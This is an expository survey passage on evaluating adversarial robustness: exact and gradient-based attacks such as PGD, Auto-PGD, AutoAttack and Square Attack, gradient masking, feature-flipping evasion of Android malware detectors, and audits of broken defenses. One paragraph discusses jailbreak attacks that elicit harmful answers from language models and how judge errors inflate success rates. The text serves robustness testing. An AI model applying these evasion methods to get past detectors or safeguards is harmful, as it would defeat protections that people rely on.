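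If the attacker may change every feature, the attack from the first section, which moves each feature by the full ε, is optimal. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) gives a short proof. By Hölder's inequality, the score can change by at most the largest change to any feature times the sum of the absolute weights, and this attack reaches that maximum.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Because the attack is exact for this classifier, 99% is the true rate on those images. With more than two labels, a tester can repeat the calculation for each wrong label, since the difference between two linear scores is also linear.

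Some nonlinear classifiers have the same property. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies ensembles of decision stumps. A stump compares one feature with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers, and the ensemble adds these numbers up. The score jumps when a feature crosses a threshold, but each feature still contributes to it separately. Under a feature budget, a tester can find the most each feature could lower the score, sort the results and add up the k largest reductions. This gives the exact answer in little more time than the sorting takes.

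For the same classifiers, the problem is much harder under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, because crossing different thresholds uses up different amounts of the budget. Wang and colleagues prove that it is then NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

Suppose an input has a score of 8 and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 10. Pushing feature A past its threshold uses 6 units of the budget and lowers the score by 7. Changing either B or C uses 5 units and lowers the score by 5. Feature A has the largest effect, both in total and per unit of budget, but changing it leaves too little budget to change B or C, so the score stops at 1. Changing B and C instead lowers the score to −2. Under a feature budget, every change uses the same amount, so this problem does not arise.

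### An exact attack on Android malware detectors

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) uses an exact attack to compare two linear malware detectors: a standard support vector machine (SVM), the classifier type in the original DREBIN detector, and Sec-SVM, the hardened variant in the competition results above. Sec-SVM trains in much the same way, but with a lower and an upper limit on every weight. With k changes, an attacker can lower the score by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights, so limiting the weights forces the attacker to change more features.

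The data came from 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, reserved another 30,000 for simulated attackers to learn from, and tested on the rest. From more than a million features, they kept the 10,000 that best separated malware from benign apps. They compared the detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The attack sorts the features by absolute weight, largest first, and goes down the list:

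1. If the app has the feature and its weight is positive, remove it, unless it belongs to the manifest.
2. If the app lacks the feature and its weight is negative, add it.
3. Otherwise, leave the feature alone.
4. Stop once k features have changed.

The manifest is an exception because an app needs the permissions and components it declares there. Demontis and colleagues also ran a version that could only add features. Both versions are exact for the changes they allow.

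Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the standard SVM. Under attack, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, and Sec-SVM's after fifteen. Sec-SVM withstood more changes because its largest weights were smaller. The largest absolute weight, averaged over the ten runs, was about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Two changes could therefore lower the standard SVM's score by up to 5, while an attacker would need at least ten to lower Sec-SVM's score by as much.

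In both cases 40% of the malware escaped detection. Because the attack is exact, that is also the true rate on the test apps for the changes the attack could make. A weaker search against Sec-SVM therefore cannot explain its advantage.

The attack is exact only if the attacker knows the weights. Demontis and colleagues also simulated attackers who trained a substitute detector on the reserved apps, and others who estimated each weight by comparing how often its feature occurs in malware and in benign apps. These attackers sorted the features by the wrong weights, so their success rates are only lower bounds. Those who relied on frequencies succeeded less often than those who knew the weights.

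### Successes that should not count

If some counted successes are not adversarial examples, the measured rate may be higher than the true rate, so it is no longer a lower bound.

The attack on the malware detectors is exact for lists of features, but a real attacker needs an app that runs. Demontis and colleagues explain that removing features is riskier than adding them. To hide a suspicious function call, an attacker has to encrypt the code around it, which may introduce other suspicious calls. A mistake can also lead Android to shut the app down. When the attack could remove features, it mostly did so against Sec-SVM, but it mostly added features against the standard SVM. Sec-SVM may therefore be harder to evade with working apps than its results suggest.

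Rounding can undo an attack on an image. Goodfellow and colleagues note that digital images often store each pixel with 8 bits, so they lose detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Suppose the linear classifier from the first section has 784 pixels as input and weights of magnitude 0.05. Moving each pixel by 0.4/255 in the best direction changes the score by about 0.06, enough to flip the label of an image whose score is 0.05 from the boundary. But when the attacker saves the image, every pixel rounds back to its original value and the correct label returns. Rounding can also push a perturbation over the size bound, for instance by turning a change of 0.6/255 into 1/255. Testers can avoid both errors by rounding first, then checking the budget and rerunning the classifier.

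A success is also false if the perturbation changes the correct label. This is a particular risk with text, where researchers often use an automatic similarity measure to decide which paraphrases to allow. If a paraphrase passes this check but changes the meaning, the classifier may be right to change its label.

The measured rate can exceed the true rate if it counts ordinary errors as successes and the true rate does not. Mu and Lim, for instance, define an adversarial example as one whose original the classifier labeled correctly, which excludes ordinary errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of unaltered inputs, 10% of the rest are vulnerable, and an attack succeeds on half of the vulnerable ones. Over all inputs, counting ordinary errors as successes, the measured rate is 24% and the true rate is 28%. Over correctly labeled inputs, the measured rate is 5% and the true rate is 10%.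 Each measured rate is a lower bound on the true rate over the same inputs, but the 24% measured over all inputs exceeds the true rate of 10% over correctly labeled inputs.

False successes can change how attacks rank against each other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines attacks that try to get harmful answers from language models, with other language models judging whether the answers are harmful. Evaluations of this kind usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the sampled answers, so drawing more samples creates more chances for a false alarm. The paper corrects for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the correction.

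Testers of image classifiers or malware detectors can apply the same correction by checking a random sample of successes. If the measured success rate is 30%, and 40 of 50 sampled successes are genuine, the corrected estimate is 0.8 × 30% = 24%. The correction removes false successes but doesn't count adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the true rate may still be much higher.

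## How do crafting algorithms search, and why do they miss perturbations that exist?

Exact attacks like those in the previous section work only for simple classifiers. For other classifiers, a crafting algorithm has to search. Most algorithms compute a loss, a number that tends to rise as the classifier gets closer to an error, and change the input to increase it.

### One step

The most common loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a small perturbation δ,

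L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x),

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit moves every feature by the full ε, as for a linear classifier:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in the MNIST experiments described earlier. It is fast because it needs only one gradient. It can fail because that gradient describes the loss at the original input, and the loss surface may curve before the step ends.

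Suppose that one feature changes by δ and that the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score by a margin of 0.2 − 4δ + 16δ². The classifier errs when this margin is negative, which happens for δ between about 0.07 and 0.18. With ε = 0.25, a linear estimate from the slope at δ = 0 gives a margin of −0.8 after a full step. The true margin after that step is 0.2, the same as at the start, so the attack fails.

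Carlini and colleagues warn testers not to rely on the fast gradient sign method alone. Its inventors meant it to demonstrate how linearly neural networks behave, and many defenses withstand it almost perfectly.

### Many steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every step. In the form for an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

x_(t+1) = P(x_t + η × sign(∇L(x_t))),

where η is the step size. The projection P takes any feature that has left the budget, or the valid range of values, back to the nearest allowed value. In the example above, a first step of 0.1 brings the lead to −0.04, which is already an error.

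PGD can still stop too early. If ε is 8/255, ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, so an attack that starts from the original image cannot use the full budget. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defense that its developers had tested with only ten steps. On 100 images, the measured robust accuracy fell from 48% with the original attack to 0% with 100 steps.

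The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps. Very small steps delay this plateau but don't lead to better results.

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps to explore the budget and shrinks them to refine the best point it finds. The first steps have size 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, the search resumes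 from the point with the highest loss so far.

### Restarts

A climb can also end on the wrong peak. Suppose a feature may change by up to 0.3 in either direction. The loss has a small peak at +0.1, where the classifier is still correct, a low point at −0.1, and a higher peak at −0.25, where the classifier is wrong. From the original input, PGD climbs to the small peak and stays there. From any starting point below −0.1, it climbs to the higher peak. If the tester picks the starting point at random from the allowed range, a run succeeds with probability 1/3.

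In general, if a run from a random start succeeds on a given input with probability q, then r independent runs all fail with probability (1 − q)^r. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^r.

If each run independently has a probability q = 0.05 of finding a successful perturbation, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 40% after ten runs and 99.4% after a hundred. Each run needs a fresh random start, since a deterministic attack from the same starting point gives the same result.

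Restarts don't help on inputs where q is 0. Imagine 100 vulnerable images. A single run succeeds with probability 0.9 on 40 of them, with probability 0.05 on another 30, and never on the last 30. The expected number of successes is then:

| Runs per image | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with at least one success | 37.5 | 52.0 | 69.8 | 70.0 |

The measured rate levels off at 70%, although all 100 images are vulnerable. A tester who sees only the plateau could easily mistake 70% for the true rate. If a hundred runs fail on a single image, the tester can be 95% confident that q, the chance that a run succeeds, is below 3% for that image. This bound describes only the attack, and adversarial examples may exist even if q is 0.

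Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starting points has proved effective in earlier work. The benefit varies between classifiers. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) attacked three networks trained to be robust, with and without random starts, and the success rate typically changed by 0.1 percentage points or less. They compared one kind of start with another, so their result does not show how much a hundred restarts would have raised the success rate.

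### When the loss is a poor guide

An attack can raise the loss and still fail because the loss is a poor measure of how close the classifier is to an error. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose one altered image gets a probability of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.06 for each of ten wrong ones. Another gets 0.45 for the correct label and 0.55 for a single wrong one. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 compared with 0.80, but only the second is misclassified.

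The gradient of the cross-entropy can also vanish. A network turns its scores z into probabilities by computing e^z for each label and dividing by the total. With two labels, the gradient of the loss is

(1 − p) × (gradient of the wrong label's score − gradient of the correct label's score).

If the correct label leads by 20, 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it can still take full steps. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves the label of every input unchanged, but the lead becomes 200 and 1 − p falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use cannot represent a value this small, so the computer rounds it to 0. Every entry of the gradient is then 0, and PGD does not change the input.

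Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients were exactly zero in almost every entry, and PGD was ineffective against it. When they divided the classifier's scores by a constant, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

One remedy is to use the scores directly. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, so it is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Its value still depends on the scale of the scores, and an extreme scale could again cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the scores. It divides the Carlini–Wagner loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label has a score of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying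 all the scores by ten gives −30/60, which is still −0.5.

The DLR loss has weaknesses too. It needs at least three labels, so it does not apply to a detector that chooses only between "malicious" and "benign". Pintor and colleagues found a defense whose scores were almost equal for unusual inputs, which made the loss's denominator tiny and the loss a poor guide for the search. Against that defense, Auto-PGD left 20% of images correctly classified when it used the DLR loss, but only 2% when it used cross-entropy.

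### Gradient masking

A classifier masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help an attack find them. Vanishing gradients are one form of this. Defensive distillation, a once well-known defense, trains a network to output extreme probabilities. Pintor and colleagues repeated its original evaluation on 100 MNIST images and measured a robust accuracy of 95%. When they computed gradients from the scores instead of the probabilities, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

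Components whose output jumps have a similar effect. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1) before computing its scores. A tiny change to a pixel at 0.45 leaves the rounded value at 0, so the gradient is 0, but raising the pixel by 0.1 makes it white, and enough such changes may flip the label. From almost any starting point, the gradient gives PGD no direction to follow, so restarts do not help.

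A tester can get around the rounding with backward pass differentiable approximation. The tester keeps the rounding when computing labels, but computes gradients as if rounding left each pixel unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it shows which pixels to brighten or darken. The same technique works for other processing steps whose output resembles their input, such as JPEG compression.

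Some defenses alter each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random alteration may be useless for the next. In that case, the tester can average the loss or its gradient over many alterations, a method called expectation over transformation.

Training can produce masking even in a network with no special component. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples from the gradient sign method, and the method's success rate against it fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Carlini and colleagues caution that a weak version of this kind of training can succeed by turning the gradient near each image in an unhelpful direction. In the original experiment, adversarial examples crafted against a version of the network without this training fooled the trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples crafted against the trained network itself. This hints at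 masking, because an attack with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it.

### Search without gradients

Black-box attacks can succeed where gradients are misleading. An attacker can estimate a gradient from the classifier's scores by raising and lowering each feature slightly and comparing the results. This takes two queries per feature, so a single gradient requires 1,568 queries for an MNIST image and 301,056 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 color values. Practical versions use fewer queries and produce a rougher estimate.

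Square Attack does not estimate gradients at all. As Melis and colleagues describe it, the attack works as follows:

1. Start with a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Choose a random square region of the image and change the perturbation there.
3. Keep the change if it improves the loss, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares.

If the classifier returns only labels, an attacker can use the Boundary Attack. It takes random steps along the decision boundary toward the original image and keeps only those that leave the image misclassified. Carlini and colleagues say that it often finds perturbations about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries.

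Black-box attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries per image, so they can fail because they are allowed too few. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that randomized classifiers are the kind that most commonly defeats black-box attacks. When a classifier is randomized, a change to the image may seem to improve the loss only by chance. So although black-box attacks can reveal gradient masking, a classifier may still be vulnerable when both they and gradient-based attacks fail.

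### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, break down several well-known attacks into their components. One of these, a minimum-norm attack called DeepFool, treats each decision boundary as if it were flat. Under ℓ2, it estimates the distance to the boundary with wrong label i as

(z_y − z_i) / (the ℓ2 size of the difference between the two scores' gradients),

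where y is the correct label. It then moves toward the nearest boundary and repeats the calculation until the label changes. Suppose label A's score is 2 below the correct one and the gradients differ by 4, while label B's score is only 1 below but the gradients differ by 1. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 1, so DeepFool heads for A even though B has the higher score.

DeepFool's estimates of the minimum perturbation are exact for a linear classifier. If the boundary is curved, DeepFool may reach a point on it that isn't the closest to the input. For example, if the true minimum perturbation has size 0.5 but DeepFool finds one of size 0.7, a tester with a budget of ε = 0.6 will count the attack as a failure even though a perturbation within the budget exists.

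The Carlini–Wagner attack under ℓ2 instead minimizes

(size of δ)² + c × max(z_y − highest wrong score, 0).

The first term of the objective keeps the perturbation small, and the second, weighted by c, pushes it across the decision boundary. If c is too small, the perturbation doesn't cross the boundary, and if c is too large, it crosses but may be larger than necessary. The attack therefore has to search for a good c for each input, which makes it slow. The objective may also have several local minima, in which case even the best c does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

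### Attacks under a feature budget

Searching in small steps is harder when the budget limits the number of features changed, because changing a feature slightly uses as much of the budget as changing it completely. Early attacks chose features one at a time, like the greedy search against Android malware detectors described in an earlier section.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, which makes a network output a chosen label t. For each pixel, the attack computes a, the rate at which the output for t rises as the pixel brightens, and b, the same rate for the sum of all the other labels' outputs. A pixel is useful if a is positive and b is negative, and its importance is then a × |b|. The list of these values is called a saliency map.

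Few pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues evaluated pixels in pairs, adding the two a values together and the two b values together. For example, a pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1 fails the second condition, and one with a = −0.5 and b = −6 fails the first. Their sums are a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair qualifies. The attack turns the best pair fully white, removes both pixels from consideration, recomputes the map and repeats.

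Papernot and colleagues tried to make a network that classifies MNIST digits misclassify each of 30,000 images as each of the nine other digits. The attack could change up to 14.5% of an image's pixels, and it succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average.

The method is "a best-first heuristic search without backtracking", so it cannot correct a bad early choice. Rating pairs of features by adding up their separate effects does not solve the problem either. In the malware example in the previous section, features b and c got the malware past the detector only when the attacker added both. Each had a small effect on its own at the start, so this kind of attack would prefer a pair that includes a, and would fail.

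The saliency-map attack did well on an undefended network, but *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) found that both it and SparseFool, a later attack, often failed on defended ones. The paper's own minimum-norm attack succeeded on close to 100% of inputs for every network tested.

Newer attacks can change their choice of features throughout the search. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed features with a smooth approximation,

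the sum over all features of δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, almost a full feature. A change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. Because the sum varies smoothly, the attack can use its gradient to reduce the number of changed features. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original input, with a threshold of 0.3.
2. Take a gradient step. If the classifier is still correct, the step mainly aims to cause an error. Otherwise, it aims to reduce the smooth count.
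3. Undo every change smaller than the threshold.
4. If the input is now adversarial, raise the threshold so that fewer changes survive. If not, lower it.
5. Record the adversarial example with the fewest changed features so far, and repeat from step 2.

σ-zero can undo the change to a feature in one round and change that feature again in a later one. However, finding the smallest set of features to change is NP-hard in general, and σ-zero is not guaranteed to find it.

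Sparse-PGD (Zhong and Liu, 2024) splits the perturbation into the amount each pixel would change and a mask that selects the k pixels that do change. PGD updates the amounts in the usual way. For the mask, the attack gives each pixel a score, updates the scores by following the gradient, and selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

Sparse-PGD's mask selects the k pixels with the highest ratings, so it changes only if a pixel outside the top k overtakes one inside it. Small changes in the ratings usually leave the top k the same, so the search tends to get stuck. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the attack has not succeeded, Sparse-PGD assigns new random ratings.

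Even so, Sparse-PGD can perform badly against classifiers trained to resist it. Zhong and Liu trained one network on Sparse-PGD perturbations and then attacked it with a budget of 20 pixels. Sparse-PGD left at least 75.3% of the images correctly classified, but a black-box random search called Sparse-RS left only 36.2%.

Budgets with the same number are not always comparable between these papers. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with three color values. Cinà and colleagues count each color value as a feature, whereas Zhong and Liu count pixels, so Zhong and Liu's budget of 20 allows changes to up to 60 color values.

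### Combining attacks

Pooling several attacks helps most if they fail for different reasons. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a minimum test for new defenses, runs four:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps toward each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a minimum-norm attack similar to DeepFool that stays close to the original input, also for 100 steps toward each of nine labels.
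- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

In the standard version, each attack runs only on the inputs that survived the earlier ones. All settings are fixed, so a tester can't weaken the evaluation by choosing a poor step size. Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy under each of the four attacks on 49 classifiers and compared it with the lowest of the four results. The largest overestimate was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

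How much each of the four attacks contributes depends on the classifier. In the study by Melis and colleagues, the two versions of Auto-PGD accounted for all or nearly all of the successes against the three robust networks. Against a fourth network, which masks its gradients, Square Attack raised the combined success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticizes the common practice of computing a success rate for each attack and reporting the highest, instead of counting every input on which at least one attack succeeds. If each of 100 attacks succeeds on a different 1% of the inputs, the highest rate is 1% but the combined rate is 100%. Adding near-copies of the same attack helps little, because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

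### Checking an attack for faults

A tester can often detect a faulty search by looking at how it went. Pintor and colleagues developed six automatic checks for attacks that use gradients:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | A component with jumps, or numbers that round to zero |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points very close to the input, the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average | A randomized classifier or a very rough loss surface |
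| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point | A programming error |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Too few steps, or a poor step size |
| Transfer failure | The altered input fools a substitute but not the real classifier | An attack that ignores part of the defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A flat region or a bad local optimum |

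Pintor and colleagues found the programming error in four popular software libraries. Each library's version of PGD returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defenses with flawed evaluations and two networks with sound ones. Each flawed evaluation triggered at least one warning, and the sound ones triggered none. Fixing the faults reduced the seven defenses' measured robust accuracies from between 32% and 95% to 9% or less. Most of these defenses were already known to be weak, so the experiment shows that the checks recognize familiar faults.

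Carlini and colleagues recommend further tests that compare one attack result with another:

- **Remove the budget.** An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with an image of something else, so the success rate should reach 100%. A lower rate reveals a faulty attack. The test doesn't carry over directly to malware if the attacker can only add features, since no set of additions may be enough.
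- **Set ε to 0.5 in ℓ∞.** On a scale from 0 to 1, this allows the attacker to turn any image into the same solid gray. The classifier can give that gray image only one label, so with ten equally common labels its true robust accuracy is at most 10%.
- **Double the number of steps.** If the success rate rises, the original search was too short.
- **Compare attacks with and without gradients.** If a black-box attack succeeds on many inputs where a white-box attack fails, the classifier probably masks its gradients. The comparison should be input by input, since two attacks can have the same overall rate but succeed on different inputs.
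- **Try random perturbations.** Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand for each of about a hundred inputs. If they reveal adversarial examples that the main attack missed, that attack needs improvement.

A warning does not always mean the measured rate is too low. In one repaired evaluation, the measured robust accuracy was already 0%, but the check for incomplete optimization gave a warning because the loss was still rising on some images.

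Passing the tests doesn't prove that an attack is optimal either. The greedy attack on the malware detector with three features succeeds when it can add all three, so it passes the test with an unlimited budget. Its success rate never falls as the budget grows, and allowing more steps changes nothing because it stops once it has used its budget. But with a budget of two features, it still misses the adversarial example. Random testing would soon find the right pair among the three possible ones, but would be unlikely to find a single successful pair among the 27 billion in a realistic set of Android features.

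## How much does the measured rate change with the crafting algorithm?

When researchers run several attacks on the same classifier, with the same inputs and budget, the measured rates sometimes differ by a fraction of a percentage point and sometimes by most of the range from 0% to 100%. The gap depends on the classifier, the attacks and the software, so a tester cannot correct a measured rate by adding a standard amount.

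### Three attacks on one digit classifier

Bastani and colleagues made an early comparison in 2016. Their classifier was a version of LeNet, a small neural network, and it labeled 99.08% of MNIST test images correctly. The budget let each pixel change by up to 20 gray levels out of 255. They estimated the adversarial frequency, the share of images whose label some allowed change can flip, with three attacks:

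- The fast gradient sign method flipped the label of 1 test image in 10,000, or 0.01%.
- L-BFGS, the method that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013, gave 1.32%.
- A new attack based on linear programming gave 7.15%.

Each figure is a lower bound, so the true frequency on these images was at least 7.15%. A tester who used only the gradient sign method would have concluded that almost no image was vulnerable. The budget was less than a third of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed. Bastani and colleagues also point out that the nearest adversarial example need not lie in the one direction the method searches.

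L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimization method that uses gradients. The L-BFGS attack uses it to minimize a loss for a chosen wrong label plus c times the size of the perturbation, and repeats the minimization to find a good value of c.

The third attack uses the internal structure of the network. LeNet, in this version, consists largely of rectified linear units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is therefore either on or off. If every unit stays in the state it has for the original image, the whole network is a linear function of the pixels. The attack looks for an adversarial example only among images that keep all the units in their original states. It finds the smallest number t for which some image meets three conditions:

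1. Every pixel is within t of its original value.
2. Every unit is in its original state.
3. The label that originally had the second-highest score now scores at least as high as every other label.

All three conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Solving it directly took more than two minutes per image. Bastani and colleagues reduced this to about 1.5 seconds. They started with only the equations that describe the network, solved the problem, added whichever inequalities the solution violated, and repeated until it violated none. L-BFGS took about as long, so extra computing time does not explain the higher rate.

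The solution is exact only for one wrong label and one set of unit states. Suppose that a network has a single input feature x, which starts at 0, and that the correct label leads by

1 − x − 4 × max(0, x − 0.3).

The last term comes from a unit that turns on when x passes 0.3. The linear program keeps the unit off, so it searches only values of x up to 0.3, where the lead is at least 0.7. Once the unit is on, the lead falls five times as fast, and the classifier errs when x exceeds 0.44. With a budget of 0.5, a single gradient step would find an adversarial example that the linear program misses. The linear program did better on LeNet, but it would not on every network.

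Bastani and colleagues then trained LeNet further on adversarial examples from one of the two attacks and measured each resulting network with both. The table gives the adversarial frequency after two rounds of this training.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Measured with L-BFGS | Measured with the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
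| Trained on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on L-BFGS examples cut the success rate of the L-BFGS attack by a quarter, but that of the linear program by less than 3%. Bastani and colleagues describe this as overfitting. The network had learned to withstand the perturbations that L-BFGS tends to find. Training on examples from the linear program lowered that attack's own rate by 30% and the L-BFGS rate by 15%. The 15% drop is the better evidence of a real improvement, because this network had not trained against L-BFGS.

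Training on an attack's examples does not always help much, even against that attack. On a larger network for CIFAR-10, the frequency measured with the linear program fell from 61.5% to 59.6% after one round of training on the linear program's own examples.

### Published defenses that failed

A defense is a classifier, or an addition to one, designed to withstand adversarial examples. Its developers usually publish its measured robust accuracy. Other researchers have often repeated the measurement with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defense, and found a much lower accuracy.

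*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that each broke many defenses. Carlini and Wagner broke ten in 2017, Athalye and colleagues eight in 2018, Tramèr and colleagues thirteen in 2020, and Croce and colleagues nine in 2022. Later analysis has shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses are ineffective. According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues, the most common reason for the mistakes in the original evaluations is gradient masking. Corrected rates can differ from the original ones by tens of percentage points, as they did for the seven defenses that Pintor and colleagues re-examined.

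These re-evaluations show that a low success rate from the developers' own attack is weak evidence of robustness, since many such rates rose sharply when somebody else chose the attack. They do not show what share of all defenses would fail. Researchers rarely treat breaking a single defense as a publishable result, so they look for a weakness that several defenses share, and defenses with a known type of weakness are likely to be overrepresented.

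### 576 attacks built from interchangeable parts

Most robustness evaluations use a handful of well-known attacks. Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether these are the best available by taking known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. They used six kinds of component:

- four options for the loss, including none at all
- three ways of rating features, including none
- three ways of shaping each step, for ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞
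- a random starting point or the original input
- an optional change of variables that keeps every feature in its valid range
- four optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into steps

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks. Eight were already known, which leaves 568 new ones.

Sheatsley and colleagues measured how large a budget each attack needed to reduce a network's accuracy on MNIST to below 1%. The budgets in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

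| Budget type | Best known attack | Budget it needed | Budget the best new attack needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Saliency-map attack | 0.17 | 0.10 | 41% |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.24 | 0.12 | 50% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with DLR loss | 0.24 | 0.22 | 8% |

Under ℓ2, 68 of the 192 attacks did better than the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gap between the known attacks and the best attack was smallest under ℓ∞. But recombining parts at random doesn't reliably produce a strong attack. The weakest ℓ∞ attack that reached the 1% target needed a budget of 0.97, and many never reached it.

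The 1% target is a crude measure. DeepFool and FAB, two minimum-norm attacks, were among the strongest at small budgets and sharply reduced the network's accuracy with almost none. They still failed by this criterion because neither got accuracy below 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore also compared attacks over the whole range of budgets. They took the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget, then scored each attack by the area between its own accuracy curve and the curve of these lowest accuracies. None of the 576 attacks was the best at every budget.

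Sheatsley and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven datasets: three of images, two of network traffic, one of phishing websites and one of malware. They checked whether attacks ranked similarly across datasets and budget types using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Rankings for one type of budget correlated poorly with rankings for another, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not match those on any other dataset. They attribute this to the number of features, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 and an image in the next-largest datasets has 784.

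The ranking of attacks could also differ between an ordinary network and one trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks against the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the adversarially trained one. A tester who chose an attack because it worked well on an undefended network could be using one of the worst attacks against the defended network.

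Sheatsley and colleagues also ranked attacks by the size of their perturbations plus a multiple of their running time, which penalizes slow attacks. This hardly changed the ranking under ℓ∞, but under ℓ0 even a small weight on time changed it considerably.

### The same attack in different software

Testers usually take an attack from a software library instead of writing their own, and two libraries' versions of the same attack can give very different results.

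*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and the original developers' code. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, most of them built to be robust. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the classifier per image, counting both forward passes, which compute scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. AttackBench keeps the smallest successful perturbation found within this limit, even if the attack returns a worse one at the end.

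To rank the attacks, Cinà and colleagues introduced an optimality score. For each image, they take the smallest successful perturbation found by any of the attacks. Together, these perturbations give the robustness curve of an imaginary best attack. Let ρ be the classifier's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best attack's curve reaches zero, and R the area under an attack's robustness curve from 0 to ε₀. The score is

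(ρε₀ − R for the attack) / (ρε₀ − R for the best attack).

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image, and 0% if it finds no adversarial example within ε₀. The overall score is the average over the classifiers.

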